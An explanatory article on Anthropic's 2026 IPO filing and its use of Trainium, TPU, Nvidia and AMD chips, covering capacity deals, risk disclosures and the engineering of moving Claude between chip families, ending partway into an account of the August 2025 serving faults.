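# Anthropic's use of four chip families, as disclosed in its 2026 IPO filing

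## Background: AI chips, rented capacity and the IPO filing

Anthropic is an American artificial-intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. On 26 October 2026 it published its filing for an initial public offering (IPO). In it, the company disclosed that it runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says its own software assigns work to the chips and, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), credits that software with keeping costs down and reducing its dependence on any one supplier. If work can move freely among the four chip families, Anthropic can bargain with its suppliers and withstand a shortage at any of them. Otherwise, it owns or rents four separate stocks of machines, each with its own bottleneck.

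### What an accelerator does

An accelerator is a chip that quickly does the arithmetic of AI models, most of which is matrix multiplication. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in large tables. To process a piece of text, the hardware converts it into numbers and multiplies them by one table after another. The multiplications within a table do not depend on each other, so thousands of circuits can do them at the same time. An accelerator therefore uses for multipliers much of the chip area that an ordinary processor devotes to handling varied instructions in sequence.

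Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a long text. The hardware then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts all the parameters slightly. Engineers estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for inference, because tracing the error backwards takes roughly twice as many operations as the prediction. Training also uses memory for intermediate results and for the running averages that guide the adjustments, which together can take up several times as much space as the model. Large training runs use tens of thousands of accelerators at once. They must combine their adjustments after each batch of text before any can continue, so one slow link or failed chip can delay the rest.

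Inference is often limited by how fast the hardware can read memory, rather than by arithmetic. The hardware can process all the tokens in a user's prompt together, which keeps its multipliers busy. But it has to write the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before, and it must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each might run on an accelerator that reads 8 terabytes a second and performs 4 quadrillion operations a second (round figures, close to those of a recent Nvidia chip). For each token, fetching the parameters would take 12.5 milliseconds and the 200 billion operations that use them would take 0.05 milliseconds, so the multipliers would be idle most of the time. Operators therefore serve many users with each fetch. On these figures, about 250 requests would have to share a fetch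 before arithmetic became the limit. Memory capacity often runs out first, because each conversation needs its own working data, which grows with the conversation's length.

For this reason designers surround their accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data fast enough. Networking also matters, because the largest models do not fit into one accelerator's memory. Operators split them over several accelerators, which exchange partial results many times for every token. A chip with modest arithmetic speed but plenty of memory and fast links may therefore be the better buy for inference, and headline operations per second are a poor guide to a chip's value for a given job. Two accelerators can also both run Claude and still be bad substitutes for each other.

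### The four chip families

A chip family is one designer's line of accelerators together with the software that programmers need to use it.

Annapurna Labs, an Amazon subsidiary, designs the Trainium chip family. Customers use the chips through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Trainium chips are application-specific, meaning they are designed for AI work and little else. Despite the name, they handle inference as well as training. Amazon released the third generation, Trainium3, in December 2025.

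Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is also application-specific and is the oldest of the purpose-built lines. Google began using TPUs internally in 2015 and opened them to outside customers in 2018. The chip's core is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, which reduces trips to memory. TPUs are now in their eighth generation. Google develops them with Broadcom (Deutscher, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*). Broadcom is also one of Anthropic's lessors, as discussed below.

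Nvidia's chips grew out of graphics processing units (GPUs), which drew images for computer games before researchers found that the same parallel arithmetic suited neural networks. They are more flexible than the application-specific chips and come with CUDA, a programming platform that much of the field's software depends on. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone, including the cloud companies that design rival chips. Its Blackwell generation went into large-scale use in 2025, and Nvidia scheduled its successor, Rubin, for the second half of 2026.

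AMD is Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. Its Instinct accelerators have usually offered more memory per chip than Nvidia's accelerators from the same period. Its software platform, ROCm, is similar enough to CUDA to make porting CUDA code easier, though far from automatic. AMD released the MI350 series in 2025 and planned the MI400 series for 2026.

All four designers rely on foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, to make their processors. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. The designers also buy HBM from specialist memory makers. Because they may share suppliers, buying chips from all four does not necessarily provide four independent sources of supply.

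### How an AI company obtains capacity

Anthropic rarely buys chips outright. It rents or leases working accelerators from capacity sellers, companies that may or may not have designed the chips themselves. In the simplest arrangement, cloud rental, the seller owns the machines, runs the building and charges for use. Forlini names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also sells Anthropic access to its own Nvidia GPUs. In its November figures, Anthropic reported that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Long contracts usually come with a minimum commitment, a sum the customer owes over a period even if it uses less.

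An equipment lease lets the customer use specific machines for a fixed term, often in someone else's data center. The customer gains control and perhaps a lower hourly price, but takes on the risk that better chips appear before the lease ends. Deutscher reported that a leaked June draft of Anthropic's filing included such leases with Broadcom.

A company can also have a data center set up for its own use. Anthropic calls its version Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini's article in *Fortune*, partners secure the land, power and facilities and continue to manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment from them for five years. The article's headline slightly overstates Anthropic's role by saying it is setting up its own data centers. Still, the plan would make Anthropic less dependent on the cloud companies, which are its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors,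 and which might put their own needs first when chips are scarce.

How a company obtains computing capacity affects how easily it can switch chips. When a short cloud rental ends, the customer can rent elsewhere. Builders of a large AI site design the power distribution, cooling and network for particular racks of particular chips, and a long lease then commits the customer to those chips for years. Software may be able to move work between machines that Anthropic already has, but it cannot convert a hall built for TPUs into one for GPUs.

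Buyers and sellers commonly quote this capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. One gigawatt is about the average draw of 800,000 American homes. They use power as the measure because electricity is often the hardest thing to get for a new site, and a grid connection outlasts several generations of chips. It also avoids adding up different kinds of chips. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU including its share of the surrounding equipment. If cooling and other losses add a fifth, a gigawatt supports roughly half a million of these GPUs.

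Gigawatts are a poor measure of computing output, however. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the computing a gigawatt provides depends on the chip's family and generation. Announcements also differ on whether they count the power that reaches the computers or the power that enters the building, and "up to" a gigawatt may be years away. A table by the investment firm InterCapital lists Anthropic's agreement with Amazon at up to 5 gigawatts over ten years and the one with Google and Broadcom at about 3.5 gigawatts, with no dollar value. For SpaceX it lists a dollar value but no gigawatts, so the three agreements can't be totaled in either unit.

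### What a registration statement is

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before it can sell shares to the American public. For most IPOs this is Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, the accounts and the risks. The banks managing the sale use the prospectus to sell shares to investors, so the company has an incentive to present its technology well.

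Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the registered shares can sue for damages if the registration statement misstated a material fact when it took effect, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. "Material" means, roughly, important to a reasonable investor. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. In 1995, Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts but excluded IPOs from it.

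Some of the filing's passages on chips are more reliable than others. A court could check the plain statement that Anthropic uses AMD's GPUs, and lawyers on several sides will have asked for evidence of it. Vaguer praise of the company's software carries less legal risk, because courts often dismiss such language as too general for an investor to rely on. The law also allows a company to name four suppliers without giving each one's share, unless the omission makes the rest misleading. Because it is harder to sue over a risk that the company has disclosed, the section on risk factors tends to list every risk the lawyers can think of.

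Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice on its cover that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged the accuracy of the prospectus. SEC staff do read the drafts and ask for changes where disclosure looks inadequate. The cover also has a clause that delays the filing's legal effect, which would otherwise begin automatically after twenty days. No one may sell the shares until the filing takes effect.

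In the meantime the company files amendments, which can reissue the whole prospectus with new text and figures. According to Rijo, a first amendment usually either answers the SEC's comments or updates the accounts. Anthropic put its spending commitment to Google's cloud at $114.5 billion on 26 October and at about $121.3 billion one week later, so a figure cited from the S-1 needs the date of its version. Liability attaches to the statement as it stands when it takes effect, so wording from October counts in court only if it is still in that version.

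### From the June draft to the Nasdaq debut

Anthropic confidentially submitted the first draft of its IPO filing on 1 June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The SEC lets companies go through a first review privately if they publish the filing at least fifteen days before they begin presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic said in its own notice that it had not set the number of shares or the price, and that the sale would depend on market conditions.

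The figures leaked well before publication. On 21 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025, citing documents seen by Bloomberg News. Reuters and the *Financial Times* published details of the June draft on 28 September. Deutscher's summary of their reports gives the same loss, so Bloomberg's documents may well have been the draft or something close to it. In mid-October, Anthropic told investors that third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO*).

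The public filing of 26 October was 318 pages long and left the price and the number of shares blank. Its accounts stopped at 30 June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days after the end of a quarter was too little time to prepare full statements to the required standard, and disagreed with commentators who saw an attempt to hide a weak third quarter. He expected the next amendment to include the third-quarter statements and the price. Amendment No. 1, of 2 November, added the statements but not the price. It reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, slightly above the October figure, and an operating loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, covered the same update.

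Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 10 November, fifteen days after the public filing. The company proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, with Anthropic selling about 801 million and existing shareholders the rest. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, kept those terms. The main change on its cover was that the Nasdaq exchange had approved Anthropic's application to list.

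Anthropic set the final price at $83 a share, above the top of the range, and the offering grew to about 980 million shares, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO on record. Trading began on 19 November under the symbol ANT. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and reached a high of $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at just over $97.

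Reports of the company's value on that day differ by half a trillion dollars, mostly because they use different share prices. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put it at $1.5 trillion, apparently using the $83 offer price, which would imply roughly 18 billion shares. At the opening price, that many shares would be worth about $2 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO S-1 quietly undermines Nvidia's AI chip dominance* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives the same figure on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees and others have the right to receive later. At the closing price, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion.

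## What the filing says about the four chip families

In the 26 October 2026 version of the filing, Anthropic says that it trains Claude and provides its services on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. It manages the capacity from its various partners as one compute pool and uses a "proprietary orchestration layer" to choose the chips for each piece of work. Orchestration software places, starts and stops jobs across many machines. According to Forlini, Anthropic says its layer took "years of significant investment to build".

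Two Chinese news sites translated the passage on the pool, but they differ on whether price affects how work is assigned. 东方财富网's *事关算力定价权！英伟达头号梦魇藏在Anthropic招股书中* (2026) puts the description of a unified pool that Anthropic can allocate flexibly in quotation marks, so that wording is probably close to the original. It says the software assigns work according to where each chip performs best. 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露芯片策略，分析师称可能动摇英伟达定价权* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider article, says the software assigns work by price as well as performance. The mention of price may therefore be a journalist's addition. The difference is important because a customer that shifts work when prices change has leverage over its suppliers that a customer looking only at performance lacks.

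These statements could all be true under quite different arrangements. Anthropic could say that it trains and serves Claude on four chip families even if it used AMD's GPUs only for serving. It could call its accelerators one pool whether jobs move between families every hour or engineers choose a family once for each job and software then balances the load.

### From three platforms to four

Anthropic had described its hardware similarly before the filing. In March 2025, Semafor's *Amazon's Trainium chips to be tested by Anthropic* reported that the company had trained earlier Claude models on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and had agreed to train the next one on Rainier, Amazon's large cluster of Trainium chips. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* listed three "chip platforms": TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic listed the same three in April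 2026, when it announced further purchases of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom.

Anthropic therefore added AMD to its own list between April and 26 October 2026. It may have tried AMD's chips earlier without mentioning them, since such lists are not meant to be complete.

The April announcement already said that Anthropic could "match workloads to the chips best suited for them". Patrick Moorhead, who runs the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy, said of the filing that mixing chips is nothing new for Anthropic, but that the company now presents it to investors as a core strength, 凤凰网 reported.

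Anthropic's stated reasons have changed. In October 2025 it said that using several platforms helped it keep advancing Claude while "maintaining strong partnerships across the industry". A year later it told investors that the same practice made it less dependent on those partners. The two reasons can both be true, but the earlier statement came in an announcement about buying more from Google, where mentioning reduced dependence would have been awkward. The later statement also carries more legal weight.

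Anthropic may add a fifth chip family. In *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, Martindale (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was helping to design its own inference chip, with Samsung as the reported manufacturer. It would be the first of the five families that Anthropic helped design.

### The three claimed benefits

Anthropic claims that using several chip families gives it more capacity, reduces its reliance on any one supplier, and lets it keep sending workloads to the hardware that suits them. These benefits require different degrees of portability, meaning the ability to move a workload to another family at acceptable cost, speed and quality.

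Getting more capacity is the least demanding benefit, because Anthropic only has to be able to do some useful work on each chip family and never has to move a job once it has placed it. A company whose software runs only on TPUs has to wait for TPUs, while Anthropic can also take Trainium or Nvidia capacity when someone offers it. This benefit also has the strongest evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, and between May and October it signed a series of deals for SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs on top of its Amazon and Google capacity.

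Being able to run Claude on several chip families makes Anthropic less reliant on one supplier only if it can move work between them quickly and the other chips have spare capacity. The other families offer little protection against a late Trainium delivery from Amazon if moving the work takes six months or their chips are already in use.

Matching each job to the chip that runs it best saves money only if the chips differ, and the more they differ on a job, the more it costs to lose access to the best one. Suppose that serving a certain model costs $1.00 per million tokens on the best chip and $1.05 on the next best. Matching then saves five cents, and losing the best chip raises the cost by only 5%. If the next best costs $2.00, matching saves a dollar, but losing the best chip doubles the cost. Anthropic can save a lot from matching on some work and switch chips easily on other work, but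 it can't do both on the same work.

Outside evidence suggests that Anthropic matches work to chips, at least for Trainium. Three days before the filing, Chen and Patel (2026) wrote in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 for production inference and for reinforcement-learning rollouts. In a rollout, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and a grader scores the result. The training software then uses the scores to adjust the model. Although rollouts are part of training, the chips generate text during them much as they do when answering a customer.

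Chen and Patel add that Trainium has historically been less suited to research training, in which researchers keep changing the model's design and need software that supports a wide range of operations. They think Amazon is closing that gap quickly. Still, much of the training that Anthropic says it does on Trainium may consist of rollouts. In April, the company said that its Trainium2 chips "train and serve Claude", without distinguishing rollouts from other training.

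### Chip designers and capacity sellers

Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD design the chips, but Anthropic gets some of its capacity from other companies. Microsoft and SpaceX, for instance, have bought Nvidia GPUs and sell Anthropic access to them. The table lists the known suppliers of each family.

| Chip family | Designer | Known suppliers to Anthropic | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium | Amazon | Amazon Web Services | How much of the Amazon contract pays for other hardware |
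| TPU | Google, with Broadcom | Google Cloud; Broadcom, through an equipment lease; a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips | Whether the vehicle's chips are additional to those in the Broadcom lease |
| Nvidia GPU | Nvidia | Microsoft; SpaceX, through its AI division SpaceXAI; probably Lambda and Nscale | Which chips Lambda and Nscale will install |
| AMD GPU | AMD | AMD, under a conditional commitment | Who runs the AMD machines that Anthropic uses now |

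The financing vehicle bought TPUs with about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion, and leases them to Anthropic, according to the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The newsletter compiled this from the filings of four other companies. Broadcom helps Google develop the TPU, leases equipment to Anthropic and guarantees debt used to buy TPUs for Anthropic. It also lends to Anthropic, which can pay its quarterly fees under the Broadcom lease with notes, a form of debt, instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

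Lambda and Nscale are "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. Both have built their businesses largely on Nvidia's GPUs, which is why the table says "probably". *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes conditions on both companies' contracts with Anthropic. According to the 2 November version of the filing, Nscale must do its best to raise the money it needs, and Anthropic's commitment to Lambda shrinks by $34.9 billion if Lambda fails to get the lease on its facility.

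AMD's position is the hardest to judge. Anthropic lists AMD's GPUs in the present tense among the chips it uses, but the 2 November version says its commitment to AMD still depends on "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms". Anthropic could be running a modest number of AMD chips now and planning to add many more if the terms work out.

Anthropic said on 2 November that it had taken $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter from a provider it did not name. SpaceX reported about the same amount of revenue in that quarter from a "Customer B", and Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two figures but declined to conclude that they describe the same transactions. They probably do, at least in large part, given how close the amounts are.

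Anthropic therefore depends on more than four companies. Even without landlords, there are eight: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom, AMD, Lambda and Nscale. Fluidstack develops and operates data centers for Anthropic, and TeraWulf has leased it a site of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. Nvidia is not on this list because its chips reach Anthropic through other companies.

Some of these companies have more than one agreement with Anthropic. SpaceX has two that either side can end with 90 days' notice after an initial period. Google has a hosting contract, signed in March 2026 and amended through October, and expects to supply more TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031. In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Sean (2026) calculated from the 2 November version of the filing that the minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which most coverage has focused on,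 make up about 31% of Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure commitments.

The distinction between designers and sellers also affects how easily Anthropic can replace lost capacity. In an emergency, a second seller of the same chip may be more useful than a fourth kind of chip. If Microsoft runs late, Anthropic can move the work to SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs with fairly little new engineering, since the programs were written for Nvidia chips. Microsoft rents some GPU capacity from third parties and told investors in late October that part of it was arriving late, according to Sean. Amazon is the only known seller of Trainium, so if Amazon falls short, Anthropic has to move the work to a different chip family.

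Anthropic needs several chip designers because a fault in one designer's software, such as Nvidia's, could affect that designer's chips at Microsoft and SpaceX at the same time. It also needs several well-funded sellers because a neocloud would be unable to install any designer's chips if a lender refused to finance its new buildings.

### The risk factors

Anthropic is much less confident in the filing's risk factors than in its description of the pool. It writes that it has consistently worked in a "compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can meet. It also says that it has underestimated its needs in the past, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some commentators had made much stronger claims. Lena Park, writing for the news site Forkast, thought that Anthropic's spread of hardware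 and sites was "effectively decoupling its growth from the supply-chain bottlenecks" that hold back rivals, which would mean the company was not short of computing capacity.

The two parts of the filing are consistent because software can only allocate the capacity that Anthropic has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic has 100 units of capacity, 40 of them Trainium, and Amazon withholds 10 of those. If every job can run only on its own chip family, the work on Trainium shrinks by a quarter, however valuable it is. If jobs can move between families, Anthropic can cut the 10 least valuable units of work on any of them. That reduces the harm, but Anthropic still has only 90 units of capacity.

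Anthropic describes its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex" and warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", because they need the same machines for their own AI products. According to Forlini, it also warns that they may learn from its purchases how its business runs and how much computing it needs, and use that knowledge to compete with it. SpaceX has a similar conflict of interest because SpaceXAI develops the rival Grok models.

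Using several companies' chips protects Anthropic best against a problem at a single supplier, such as a construction delay or a dispute over terms. It helps little if all the suppliers run short of capacity at once. When demand for AI surges, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are likely to want more capacity for themselves just when Anthropic wants more from them.

In the 2 November version of the filing, Anthropic added a warning that some of its providers and partners rely on outside financing or credit support to buy chips and build sites. If either becomes scarce or expensive, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in total commitments in that version, of which about $213.8 billion either depend on conditions, such as financing, facilities or regulatory approval, or come with exercisable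 termination rights. If lenders became less willing to finance data centers, it could affect several sellers at once, whichever chips they planned to install.

Most risk factors give little indication of how likely a danger is. The passage on shortage deserves more weight because it describes what has already happened. The passage on financing also deserves more weight, because it looks more like a response to particular contracts than like boilerplate. Anthropic added it within a week of the first version and revised the conditions of the AMD commitment at the same time.

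Anthropic plans to address its dependence on the cloud companies with dedicated sites, under a plan called Anthropic Direct. It intends to secure buildings and power early and commit to accelerators later, once its needs are "more certain". Builders fit a site to particular racks well before it opens, so Global Data Center Hub overstates the flexibility when it concludes that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. But delaying the choice of chips by even a year would let Anthropic compare newer generations and use competition between designers to negotiate better terms.

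### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Anthropic lists the four families but does not give each one's share of its work. Forlini and Global Data Center Hub, who describe the 26 October version, do not report which models Anthropic trains on which chips or how often it moves work between families. The 2 November amendment added third-quarter accounts, the figure for short-term capacity and the new warning about financing. Cape Fear Advisors compared the amendment closely with the first version and mention no breakdown by family.

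The amendments of 10 and 17 November drew attention mainly for the terms of the offering. They also added material before the risk factors, which began on page 26 in October and on page 30 in the 17 November version. No figures for Nvidia's share of Anthropic's work became news, although Nvidia's investors would have been quick to notice any.

The shares matter because Anthropic's wording would fit either an even split among four suppliers or heavy reliance on one. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' shares. One divided by that sum is the effective number of suppliers. If each chip family did a quarter of Anthropic's work, the sum would be 0.25 and the effective number would be four. If the shares were 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, the sum would be about 0.54 and the effective number about 1.9.

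Outsiders can't calculate each chip family's share of the work from the contracts. In the 2 November version of the filing, the minimum commitment to Google is only about a tenth larger than the one to Amazon, but it covers a little over seven years, while Amazon's covers ten. Sean spread each commitment evenly over its term and got about $16.5 billion a year for Google, 50% more than the $11.0 billion for Amazon. These figures don't measure the work done, because the families differ in how much computing a dollar buys, and part of the Amazon money goes to Graviton, Amazon's line of general-purpose processors, rather than to accelerators.

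The accounts divide computing spending by purpose rather than by chip family. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and, by estimate, less than a third on serving customers. If the accounts gave the same split for each chip family, readers could see whether Trainium is used mostly to serve customers, as Chen and Patel's report suggests, and whether AMD's chips are used for any training.

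Data on how much work moves between chip families would be more informative about the pool than each family's share. A stable split of 40, 30, 25 and 5% might come from software that reassigns work all day or from four groups of engineers who never exchange a job. Anthropic could show which is the case by publishing the proportion of accelerator hours that changed family in a quarter, or the time it took to move a large job when a supplier failed to provide the expected capacity.

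Some of the missing numbers are in the exhibits but redacted. According to Rijo, the redactions include the prices per chip pod (a block of linked accelerators) and the units of capacity that trigger Amazon's funding. SEC rules allow a company to withhold contract terms that it treats as private or confidential if they are also not material. Without the prices per pod, an outsider can't check whether Anthropic's software sends work to the cheapest suitable chip.

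## How Claude is made to run on different chips

Anthropic's orchestration software can send a job to a chip family only after engineers have made the model run properly on those chips. A Claude model has the same parameters and performs the same mathematical operations on every chip, but a program that performs them on a TPU will not run on a Trainium chip. Engineers have to prepare a version of the program for each family, make it fast enough to be worth using, and check that users get equally good answers from it.

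### From the mathematics to a working service

Researchers write a model in a framework, a programming library that lets them specify mathematical operations without saying how a chip should carry them out. The two best known, PyTorch and JAX, both work on all four chip families, so this part of a model's code is fairly easy to move from one family to another.

A compiler translates the framework code into instructions for one kind of chip. It sets the order of the operations, selects which intermediate results to keep close to the multipliers, and merges neighbouring operations so that the chip accesses memory less often. The right choices depend on the chip's layout. TPUs have a few large grids of multipliers, for example, while GPUs have many smaller units.

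A kernel is a small, hardware-specific program that carries out one operation. Engineers often write kernels by hand for the operations that take the most time, because a compiler can miss a much faster method. A kernel that multiplies two large tables cuts them into tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory and fetches the next tile while the multipliers work on the current one. If the tiles are too small, the multipliers finish before the next one arrives. The best tile size varies from chip to chip, as does the number of threads that run in lockstep, which is 32 on Nvidia's GPUs and 64 on AMD's MI355X.

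| Chip family | Usual compilers | Common languages for hand-written kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium | Neuron | NKI |
| TPU | XLA | Pallas |
| Nvidia GPU | CUDA, Triton | CUDA C++, Triton |
| AMD GPU | HIP, Triton | HIP, Triton |

Triton works on both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, but general-purpose code can be slow. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, has a fast AMD kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. The kernel handles only certain table sizes. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has other dimensions, so vLLM has to use much slower Triton kernels for it, according to vLLM's *Beyond Porting* (2026). The model runs on AMD's chips either way, so a list of supported chips is a poor guide to how useful each one is.

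Developers often release a new technique with a kernel for only the latest Nvidia hardware, according to Hugging Face's *Creating custom kernels for the AMD MI300*. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, worked with AMD to write three kernels for serving one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on eight AMD GPUs.

Engineers must also choose a number format. They often train a model in 16 bits per parameter and serve it in eight or four, because numbers with fewer bits take less time to fetch from memory. The 100-billion-parameter model in the background section, which took 12.5 milliseconds to fetch at eight bits per parameter, would take 6.25 milliseconds at four.

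Four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so chips multiply each small block of parameters by a shared scale. Nvidia and AMD do this differently, as Shan, Nishball and Xie explain in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (2026). AMD's MI355X uses the MXFP4 format, in which 32 parameters share a scale that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 and a more finely graded scale, plus another scale for the whole table. If the largest number in a block is 10, MXFP4 would typically use a scale of 2 and store the number as 8 or 12, while NVFP4 could use a scale of 1.625 and store it as 9.75. NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per parameter, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. The MI355X can't use NVFP4 directly, so engineers who have prepared a model in that format must convert it and test it again.

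Anthropic then splits its models across tens of chips or more, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One method divides each table among the chips, which then have to exchange partial results at each layer. For mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token, engineers can also put different experts on different chips.

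How far to split a model depends on the links between the chips. An MI355X server connects eight GPUs directly, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 in one rack. Shan and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts in each expert layer. Spreading them over 64 GPUs instead of eight puts four on each GPU instead of 32, which frees memory for conversations. But more chips mean more communication. *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that when vLLM's developers tuned MiniMax M3, another open model, on the MI355X, splitting its tables over two GPUs gave 31.6% more output per GPU than splitting them over four.

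Finally, engineers check that the new version gives equally good answers. They can't require identical output, because chips round numbers and the order of additions changes the rounding. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. If the chip adds the two 1s first, the total is 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the differences much smaller, but they can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. After that, the answers diverge. Engineers therefore compare probabilities and test scores over many prompts and decide how much difference to accept.

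All of these steps interact. According to AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* (2026), serving the Kimi K2.5 family on the MI355X required AMD's engineers to tune the attention kernels, the multiplications for the experts, the communication between chips and the scheduler that decides which requests run together. Engineers would have to redo much of that work for a TPU.

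### Why inference is easier to move than training

Inference reads a model's parameters without changing them. To move inference to new chips, engineers load a converted copy of the model onto them, test it, and send it a small share of the requests. If something goes wrong, they can send those requests back to the old chips. A conversation can also change chips partway through, because the new machines can rebuild its working data by processing the text again.

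To move a training run in progress to different chips, engineers have to transfer the model's parameters and the running averages that guide their adjustment at each step. For a model with a trillion parameters, these might take up about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link could copy in roughly 20 minutes. Getting the run to continue as before is harder. Engineers may have to split the model differently across the new chips, and they need kernels for tracing errors backwards as well as for making predictions. The new chips' network also has to combine the adjustments without slowing the run.

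Rounding differences matter more in training than in inference because each training step starts from the result of the last. If a faulty kernel makes the parameter adjustments slightly worse, engineers may not notice for weeks. They then have to return to an earlier saved copy and pay to rerun the lost steps. A faulty inference kernel can seriously harm users, but it doesn't change the parameters.

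A new model design can make training hard to set up even without a move to another chip. In a technical blog post on training DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the MI355X, AMD said that the model mixes three kinds of attention across its 43 layers and routes each token through a pool of 256 experts. These and other design choices violated assumptions built into Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training program. Moorhead, the analyst who commented on the filing, also said that switching chips remains difficult, especially for training, and that only the largest AI companies can afford it, 凤凰网 reported.

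Meta, for example, runs Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA accelerators in one fleet to cut costs and avoid dependence on a single supplier. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models on the AMD part of that fleet. The paper has 58 authors, which suggests that this took a lot of work.

A company can avoid the hardest kind of move by choosing a chip family before a run starts and staying with it. It can also divide reinforcement learning between two families, with one generating the rollouts and the other adjusting the model. Anthropic's use of Trainium for rollouts would fit this arrangement. But the training software uses the probability that the model assigned to each token in a rollout. If the two families calculate noticeably different probabilities, the software gives some choices too much credit or blame, and training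 can become unstable. Engineers therefore have to match the two families' calculations more closely than they would for two separate chat services.

### The faults of August and September 2025

In 2025, Anthropic had trouble keeping Claude's quality equal across the three chip families it was using to serve the model: Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Users began to complain about worse answers in early August, and the cause was three separate faults that overlapped. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), and published a detailed explanation.

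The first was a routing error. On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming one-million-token context window. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.) The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

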